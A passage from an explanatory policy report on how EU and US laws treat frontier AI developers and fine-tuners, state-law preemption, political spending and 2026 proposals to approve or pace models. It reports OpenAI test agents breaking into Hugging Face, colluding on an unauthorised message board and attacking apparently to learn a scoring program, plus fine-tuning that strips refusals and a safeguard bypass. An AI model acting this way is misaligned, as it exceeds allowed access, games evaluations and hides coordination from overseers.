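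The official's reading is sensible policy, since an intrusion does the same damage whether or not the model is for sale. But that reading is hard to find in the text, and a court may eventually have to decide. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that similar future incidents may not be. A narrow reading would favour the companies that do the most internal testing with their strongest models, mainly the incumbents.

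Even a clear duty would depend on companies noticing what their agents do. Outside researchers found both the RubyGems episode and the wiki takeover. Virkkunen said in November that companies were sometimes unaware of their agents' actions and that her office had learned of some cases from the press. Because the Code's deadlines start only when a provider learns of its model's involvement, a company that monitors its agents poorly has more time to report.

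## Rules for those who modify another developer's model

Most small AI companies fine-tune a larger developer's model instead of training a large model from scratch. The Stack quoted a European Commission spokesperson as saying that many EU businesses do not develop general-purpose models themselves. For these companies, the thresholds matter mainly if changing someone else's model legally makes them its developer. A five-person start-up could have duties meant for Google if every modifier counted as a developer. But exempting all modifiers would let a company cheaply undo the safety work the law required of the original developer.

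### The EU's one-third rule

Under the AI Act's preamble, fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but the Act does not say when this makes the modifier the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before providers' duties began, treat a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original model.

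A company can apply the rule in four steps.

1. Check who made the change. Further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, the Commission looks at who controls the model's weights.
2. Find or estimate the original training compute and divide it by three.
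3. If no estimate is possible, use a fallback. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it does not.
4. Compare the result with the compute used for the modification.

The Commission made the threshold relative because training compute grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data. Training a large model on a thousand documents takes more compute than training a small one on the same documents, so a fixed threshold would catch modest changes to large models. To cross the relative threshold, a modifier has to train on roughly a third as much data as the original developer used.

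The fallbacks can be much stricter than the rule they replace. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train but its developer kept the figure secret. The threshold under the rule would be 10^24 FLOP, while the fallback is thirty times lower. A modifier can usually avoid the fallback if the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data, because the modifier can then estimate the training compute with the formula given earlier.

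A developer whose modifications cross the threshold has to document only those changes. Its copyright policy and training data summary need to cover only the data it added. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this lets "the vast majority of developers" build on existing models without excessive burden.

The FAQ omits an important exception. If the original model has systemic risk, the guidelines presume that the modified one does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the full safety duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effect of such a large change.

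The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Lawyers also differ on how firm the one-third line is. Freshfields writes that the Commission assumes that a change above the line is significant, while CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls the line a rule of thumb and treats the significance of the change as the test. The guidelines support CMS's reading, since the Commission calls the line an "indicative criterion" in them and expects case-by-case assessment.

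The Commission expected few modifications to cross the threshold for modifiers at first and said it might change its approach later, but it does not seem to have done so by mid-2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one passage and July 2026 in another, but describes the same 10^23 threshold and no new rule for modifiers. The European Commission's download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the original date and lists no revised text.

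### A light fine-tune and a heavy retraining

A start-up that sells contract-review software might download DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and fine-tune it with three passes over 100 million tokens of legal text. By the earlier formula, the added compute is 6 × 37 billion × 300 million, or about 6.7 × 10^19 FLOP. The threshold is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 16,000 times higher, and the start-up would have to train on almost 5 trillion tokens to reach it. At the computing price DeepSeek gave for its own final training run, the fine-tuning would cost about $110, and reaching the threshold would cost about $1.9 million. Even under the fallback, the start-up would be 500 times below the threshold.

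Some companies change a model far more. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, reportedly built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The following figures are hypothetical, not Cursor's. A company starts from an open model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so its threshold is 10^24. It then improves the model's coding through reinforcement learning, using 8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate the model's attempts at problems and 4 × 10^23 to update the model. The total of 1.2 × 10^24 is 40% of the original compute, which would make the company a provider.

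However, the company could argue that it is still below the threshold. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". They expressly add the compute used to generate private training data only for models with systemic risk. If the attempts don't count, the company has added only 13% and has no obligations. The ambiguity matters because developers now do much of their training this way.

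The stakes for this company are low either way, because a business that has just spent about $2 million on computing can afford to document its changes and summarise its data. Becoming a provider costs far more when the original model has systemic risk, but so does the modification needed to become one. The presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 FLOP, so the modifier would have to add at least a third of that, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This would cost about $5.6 million at DeepSeek's efficiency, and other companies would probably pay more. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or $21 million at the same efficiency. SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning was of the same order, at $10 million.

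The rule works less well for models just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Adding 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The modifier has added only 22%, however, and is probably not a provider. The original developer never crossed the threshold, so possibly nobody owes the safety duties for the resulting model.

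### SB 53 counts the total

California has no separate rule for modifiers. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, SB 53 adds the compute from fine-tuning and other later modifications to the compute from the original training, and applies only if the total exceeds 10^26 FLOP. The contract-review start-up's total would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the law would not apply to it, or to anyone else who makes modest changes to a model well below 10^26.

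The law is less clear when the original model was already trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If a company fine-tunes such a model with 10^21 FLOP, the total still exceeds the threshold, so the company might count as a frontier developer.

In *California SB 53*, the law firm Nelson Mullins advises companies to list every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate its cumulative compute. A company that followed this advice literally would count the original developer's compute and conclude that the law covered it.

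The wording of the law suggests a narrower reading. The law covers whoever trained a frontier model or began to train one, and its definition also refers to the computing power that this person has used or intends to use. A company that added 10^21 FLOP used a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine also supports the narrower reading in its analysis of New York's similar law, concluding that companies that only build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. But building on a model does not necessarily include training it further. None of these commentaries directly discusses a small addition, and no court appears to have ruled on one.

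The narrow reading also avoids an absurd result. On the wide reading, a bank with $2 billion in revenue that spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a frontier model would become a large frontier developer, subject to the full duties and the risk of penalties. A start-up below the revenue threshold would owe only the lighter duties. Few companies are affected so far, because most of the models that probably exceed 10^26 FLOP are closed.

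The outcome is less clear when neither developer used 10^26 FLOP alone but their combined total exceeds it. The table compares this case with the others.

| Original model (FLOP) | Added by the modifier | Added share | Provider in the EU? | Covered by SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^19 | 0.002% | No | No |
| 3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 40% | Yes, if all the compute counts | No |
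| 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 39% | Yes, with full safety duties | No |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 22% | Probably not | Unclear |
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^21 | 0.0005% | No | Probably not |

### Cheap changes that remove safeguards

Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have repeatedly found that a small amount of further training can weaken these refusals, sometimes unintentionally. The model already has the knowledge from its original training, so fine-tuning only has to make the model more likely to reveal it, which takes a tiny fraction of the original compute.

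This is a serious problem for any rule based on compute. The contract-review start-up used 0.002% of the original compute for an ordinary business purpose, and someone who wanted to remove the model's refusals might use less. A threshold low enough to cover that person would also cover the start-up and almost everyone else who fine-tunes a model. If complying cost $10,000, the start-up would pay about ninety times as much for paperwork as for computing. People who wanted to misuse the model would probably not file the paperwork, as critics of licensing said in 2023.

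An incumbent that sells only closed models could gain from a low threshold for regulating modifiers. Its rivals' open models would become more expensive to build on, and some customers would turn to the incumbent's fine-tuning service. Those customers might not count as modifiers, because the weights would stay with the incumbent. An incumbent's request for a low threshold would be better evidence of ladder-pulling than its support for SB 53.

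A high threshold for regulating modifiers protects start-ups but leaves the original developer as the only party the law covers. SB 1047 would have made original developers take reasonable care over some models that others derived from theirs. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 wanted a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified. That request is reasonable if the modifier is responsible instead, but if the law also exempts the modifier, nobody has to check the modified model.

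*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) compares several other ways of choosing which modifiers to regulate, all of which have problems. A threshold based on company size is easy to check and applies to the companies with the most resources, but size is a poor guide to risk. Regulating whoever controls the model's weights would reach people who can reduce the risk, but it might penalise open models unfairly. It would also miss changes made through a developer's online service, though in that case the original developer is probably better placed to act.

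### Judging a change by its effect

A rule could instead depend on how the modification changed the model. The Commission's research centre published one method by outside experts in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025). The experts suggest testing the model before and after the change, propose two ways to compare the results, and leave the choice of threshold to policymakers.

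The first method scores both models on four broad abilities and adds up the absolute differences. If the original scores 3, 4, 2 and 5 and the modified version scores 3, 5, 2 and 4, the distance between them is 2. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this method for deciding whether a general-purpose model has become a new one, because it measures broad changes. But a modification that only stops a model from refusing harmful requests could leave all four scores unchanged, so the distance would be zero even though the model had become more dangerous.

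The second method compares the two models' answers to individual questions and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each question has two possible answers and both models are right 80% of the time. If their answers were independent, they would agree on 68% of the questions, because both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they agree on 90%, the score is (90 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68), or about 0.69, where 1 means they always agree. Regulators could choose questions from one sensitive area, so this method is better suited to finding a narrow but dangerous change, though its results depend heavily on which questions they choose.

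Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and so its risk, may change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest measuring tendencies too, but leave that to future work. The most useful addition for rules on modified models would be a measure of whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

Testing could cost small companies more than a compute threshold would. The contract-review start-up's $110 fine-tune might need thousands of dollars of testing, and the start-up would also have to test the original model unless that model's developer had published comparable results. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest using the amount and type of fine-tuning as a cheaper stand-in, but that brings back the problem of cheap changes. Lawmakers could limit the cost by requiring a short, standard test of refusals, and only from companies that publicly release modified versions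 of models with systemic risk. This would spare the contract-review start-up, since DeepSeek-V3 is below the systemic-risk threshold, but it would not stop someone from releasing a modified model anonymously.

The EU already has some room to judge changes this way. The guidelines' basic test is whether a modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third line is only an indicator. The Commission could therefore argue that someone who cheaply stripped the safeguards from a model with systemic risk had become its provider and taken on all the safety duties. But its FAQ says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass the one-third line. A company that relied on the FAQ would have a good argument that it had no duties.

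## The push to override US state AI laws in 2025 and 2026

Many state AI laws do not concern frontier models, and some apply to companies of any size. Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state laws aimed specifically at AI. Supporters in the Senate made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband grants so that it could stay in the bill, but on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

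The moratorium would have blocked state laws and replaced them with almost nothing. Supporters said overriding state laws would protect start-ups, but much of the political funding for the idea came from OpenAI's president and OpenAI's investors. Preemption could help small companies or large ones, depending on which state laws it removes.

### The case for small developers

Suppose a start-up sells software that ranks job applicants. An employer in New York City can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. In Illinois, even an employer with one employee must tell applicants when it uses AI in hiring. Each law has its own definitions and notices, and the start-up's customers will expect help complying with both.

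If all fifty states had their own AI laws and a start-up with $2 million in revenue paid a lawyer $20,000 to deal with each, it would spend $1 million, or half its revenue. The same $1 million would be 0.002% of revenue for a company with $50 billion. Under a single national law, the start-up would pay $20,000, or 1% of its revenue. The fixed-cost argument against safety rules is also a good argument against separate state laws.

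A company can often save money by following the strictest state's rules everywhere, but that fails when the rules conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Schruers argued that the costs of complying with such rules fall most heavily on small businesses and could lead some services to leave a state, as some German developers withdrew apps after the GDPR.

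The figures advocates cite are less convincing. OpenAI asked the federal government in 2025 for relief from "781 and counting" state AI bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*. These were proposals, and most proposals fail. CCIA later counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine. Such counts are a poor measure of cost, because a law that sets up a study group counts as much as one that requires audits.

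CCIA's chief economist also estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, based on his assumption that businesses would adopt AI faster and become more productive. The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of economic growth and doesn't measure what a start-up pays to comply with state laws.

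### Laws that reach start-ups and laws that exempt them

The state laws in dispute include the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. A start-up that trains no model above 10^26 FLOP has no obligations under any of them. Only California's SB 53 could have been among the 131 laws that CCIA counted, because the other two became law after the count.

The start-up in the example would face other laws. Besides the two hiring rules, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, names four state measures that would almost certainly fall under a broad federal ban on regulating AI development:

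- a Texas law that, among other things, prohibits developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes;
- California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data;
- Colorado's SB 189, which replaced a stricter law on algorithmic discrimination;
- California's privacy regulations on automated decisions.

None of these six rules has a compute threshold, although California's privacy regulations don't apply to many of the smallest businesses. The list is far from complete, but it shows why the argument about start-ups supports overriding some state laws much better than others. Overriding SB 53 would save the hiring start-up nothing and would mostly benefit the five or so companies that the law fully covers.

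### Sacks accuses Anthropic

On 13 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on AI's risks. He wrote that people were dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

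Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that, to protect start-ups, Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue and had proposed an early version of it. He added that harming start-ups made no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

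The exemption is the better of Amodei's two arguments, but he overstated it when he wrote that the law applied only to the very largest companies. Smaller frontier developers have some duties too. His point about customers doesn't answer the charge, because an incumbent could want many start-ups to buy access to its model, as they do with Anthropic's Claude, and still not want any of them to train a rival.

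Sacks's claim about the "frenzy" is also hard to defend. Anthropic had backed a law that put almost no duties on start-ups, and it could hardly have been the main cause of more than a thousand bills on subjects from deepfakes to hiring. The charge would be stronger if Anthropic had lobbied for laws that reach small companies, but Sacks named no such laws in his post. He repeated the charge in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

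Most public comment on behalf of start-ups came from investors, including Sacks and Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock. Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and said that Greylock had invested in it (Fortune (2025)). Start-ups themselves were less prominent, though a few, such as Elicit, had registered support for SB 53.

### The executive order and the pressure on states

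Late in 2025 Republican leaders in the House tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the funding from a federal broadband programme.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, head of the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected within days. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the administration then turned to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. On 1 July 2026 the commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that existing federal rules already override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.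 EPIC replied that the commission had no such power.

The order could still put pressure on legislators. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The original law covered developers of any size, so replacing it probably helped some start-ups.

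Utah's HB 286 is more revealing, because its heaviest duties fell on developers that trained models above 10^26 FLOP and earned at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish safety plans and, for chatbots that many minors might use, child protection plans. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which died in the Senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent. Concern for start-ups cannot explain opposition to a bill that exempted them, though the White House may have objected to any state regulating a national industry.

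### The federal bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft combined federal rules on transparency, incident reports and audits with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

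Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI risk, called the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier AI but thought that the ban made it worse than nothing. He expected judges to look at what a state law does, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because in practice it regulated how slaughterhouses operated. A state law on chatbots for children could fail for the same reason if developers had to retrain their models to comply. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze.

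Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets.

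| Measure | State rules it targets | Federal duties in their place | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws specific to AI, for ten years | Almost none | Senate removed it |
| Executive Order 14365 | "Onerous" AI laws, through lawsuits and grants | None | In force |
| Great American AI Act, draft | Laws on developing any AI model, for three years | Transparency, incident reports, audits | Replaced by a narrower bill |
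| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier transparency, audit and incident rules | The same three, plus emergency powers | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Only weaker state rules in those areas | The same, with wider reporting | Summary published |

The FRONTIER Act would do almost nothing for the start-up with the hiring software, because it would not override state rules on how businesses use AI. It addresses the complaints of companies that train frontier models, but those companies could already meet the three state laws mostly with one set of documents.

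The bill sorts developers above 10^26 FLOP by spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, counting its affiliates. It must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, and must also let a licensed outside body assess its controls continuously.

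Suppose a challenger with revenue of $100 million a year trains a frontier model after spending $1.5 billion in three years. The three states would require little more than a basic report and incident notices, while the federal bill would require the framework and the audit. So for a well-funded company chasing the leaders, the federal bill is stricter than the state laws it would replace. But a company that can spend $1.5 billion can afford an audit, and the federal official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

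### Political spending

Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and investors including Andreessen Horowitz funded Leading the Future, a super PAC that launched in August 2025. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. A rival network, Public First, launched a few months later to support stricter regulation, and its donors included Amodei.

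| Donor or group | Amount | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Spending on the 2026 midterms | NDTV Profit |
| Public First | Over $63 million | The group's own count of its spending | NDTV Profit |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $116 million | Their contributions, mainly to Republicans | Miller and colleagues |
| Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | $50 million | Their contributions, mainly to Republican campaigns | Miller and colleagues |
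| Dario Amodei | $1 million | Gift to Public First | Sledge |
| Anthropic | Millions | Gift to a non-profit linked to Public First | Sledge |

The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), for which Sledge analysed federal election records. Adding them together could count the same money twice, once as a gift to a committee and again as that committee's spending. The two donor couples also gave to candidates for reasons unrelated to AI.

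Meta's California committee targeted state races, which is sensible for a company worried about state laws but makes its spending harder to compare with money spent on Congress.

The two networks spent the most on the race of Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him in the Democratic primary, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. Using federal records, Sledge counted a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, out of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all the primaries. Brockman, who had already given Leading the Future $25 million, then dropped plans to give another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

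Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won, but many ran in safe seats. Ten of the 17 that Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener. These results don't show how much influence either side bought. Byron Donalds, for example, won the race for governor of Florida with more than $2 million in support from Leading the Future, then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

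Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the gift on elections, so the company did not directly pay for the campaign to elect Bores. But the gift could still free up the group's other money for politics, so Anthropic was helping to strengthen the side that wanted stricter rules. The rules Public First defended, such as the RAISE Act, exempted start-ups from the full duties, which weakens the claim that Anthropic was paying to shut them out.

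### Why some incumbents wanted preemption

Incumbents had two reasons to want federal law to replace state law. A single standard is cheaper to follow, so a company that sells nationwide would benefit even if the standard were strict. A company may also expect Congress to pass weaker rules than the states, or none, and the moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state ones. OpenAI's 2025 request was similar. The company offered to share data with the government voluntarily in return for relief from state bills.

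By June 2026 OpenAI was proposing federal rules as well. In its blueprint, it asked for mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models, and for preemption of state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". But it said CAISI should not "approve or block deployments", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised the proposal for describing preemption in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the federal system would depend on.

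That order of priorities is evidence that the push would weaken AI regulation, because the states would lose their powers under clear wording while the federal duties would have to wait for officials to define them. It is poor evidence of ladder-pulling, because rules that already exempt small developers do not keep them out, and removing those rules has little effect on them.

OpenAI went further on 9 September 2026, when Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) reported that this came after some of OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems during testing. Lehane wanted the rules to cover only the handful of well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems, and to exempt start-ups and researchers. He also promised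 that OpenAI would support state bills until Congress acted, and endorsed four in California, including the two on AI auditing.

Lehane called this approach "reverse federalism", in which states agree on common rules that Congress later makes national. The essay was a real change from asking for relief from 781 bills, and Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills. He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, though the company had not registered support while legislators were debating the bill. A company's endorsement of a law after it passes is much weaker evidence of its views than its position during the vote.

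Lehane still requested preemption in the essay. He continued to recommend the June blueprint as the path to a federal law, and wrote that harmonising state rules did not mean freezing them. OpenAI therefore still aimed to replace state frontier rules with national ones, but it now accepted that the states could act first and that the national rules should be mandatory.

Critics answered that OpenAI was asking for duties it already performed. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argued that such rules become "a compliance floor that a large company steps over" and that a smaller one has to build a department to reach. This is the kind of mandatory standard Salop and Scheffman described, which is cheap for the incumbent to meet. The objection would be serious if Congress removed the exemptions Lehane asked for. With them, it applies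 mainly to a company that has just reached the frontier.

### Anthropic's condition

Anthropic also prefers one national standard to fifty state ones, but in practice its position is that states should keep their laws until Congress passes a strong enough replacement. Amodei said in 2025 that the company opposed the moratorium because it would have blocked state action "without offering a federal alternative". He said he had proposed a federal transparency standard months earlier, and that Anthropic backed SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

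Opponents of state regulation can reply that this position gives Anthropic a bargaining advantage. Every state law it supports worsens the patchwork and adds to the pressure on Congress to pass a national law, which Anthropic has already offered to outline. This describes the incentive fairly, and OpenAI's reverse federalism works the same way. But these state laws barely affect small companies, so the pressure falls mostly on Anthropic and its largest competitors, which weakens the accusation.

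Supporters of state laws worry that a federal law strong enough today may be too weak in three years. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A federal law could meet Anthropic's condition when it passed and stop meeting it soon afterwards. Bullock pointed out that states have found it much easier to pass AI laws than Congress has, so broad preemption might lock in a 2026 standard while the technology changed.

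Trahan tries to solve this problem in her revision of the FRONTIER Act. Under the summary she published on 19 November 2026, the federal rules would be a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. Butler similarly argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections. But a floor gives up the uniformity that CCIA and many companies wanted, because any state could still add its own stricter audit or shorter deadline. Someone would also have to decide which of two laws protects people more. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than a 15-day one, but it is harder to compare a law that requires audits with one that has larger fines.

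### Where the fight stood in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build new AI models with little human involvement. The bill introduced in July will lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so she will have to reintroduce it.

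Democrats alone cannot pass a federal AI law. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome opposition in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans, and Trump could veto the result. Blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one, which helps a company whose main aim is to avoid new federal duties. It is less useful to a company that wants state laws to disappear, because they stay in force while Congress does nothing. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, and Fiefia, who won a seat in Utah's Senate, plans to bring his bill back in 2027.

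## The 2026 proposals to slow and approve frontier models

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act rely mainly on disclosure, incident reports and audits. In June 2026 Anthropic asked for more, including a government power to block models, and on 30 November its chief executive and OpenAI both published proposals to limit AI progress. A rule that can delay a release is closer to the licensing Altman requested in 2023 than to SB 53, so the charge of pulling up the ladder is more plausible for these proposals than it was in California.

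### Why disclosure no longer seemed enough

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gave Anthropic's reasons in June. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly how AI would become dangerous or how to test for it, so a detailed law might have created pointless duties and missed the real risks. Anthropic backed transparency laws to gather evidence, and Amodei now thought that evidence existed. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities, he said, could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He wanted governments to treat frontier models like aircraft, which must pass technical tests and which a regulator can ground.

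A month later, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

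The intrusion hurt nobody and did little damage. But Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He sells AI, and his forecast could be wrong. The intrusion is well documented, however, and a published safety plan did not prevent it.

### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that both train large models and have large AI revenues or research budgets. They would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would report serious incidents within 15 days and certify every year that they had followed their own safety plans. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, examine the most capable models and publish a review,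 including any disagreement with the company's estimate of the risk.

Anthropic offered several options for blocking a model and left the choice to lawmakers. In the main one, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

- the developer had not published the required documents or completed the evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
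- the company or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the developer, forbid further releases until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. This is lighter than licensing because developers would not need permission for each release.

Anthropic also listed ways to restrain the agency. Lawmakers could require it to go to court, forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk, and require it to treat equally capable models alike. These limits would make it harder for an incumbent to persuade officials to delay a rival. They would also make the evaluator very powerful, because an agency that cannot use its own judgement would have little basis to act if the evaluator were lenient.

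### The export-control order and the October draft

In the same month, the government restricted access to Anthropic's models without such limits. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June that required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

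Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that officials worried about a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5's hacking abilities. According to the firm, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic also said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*).

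The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* adds that OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Altman said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

Official discretion can therefore hurt the firm that asks for regulation, which makes it a risky way to hold back rivals. It might still hurt a start-up more, because Anthropic could sell its other models while it worked with the department to get the order lifted.

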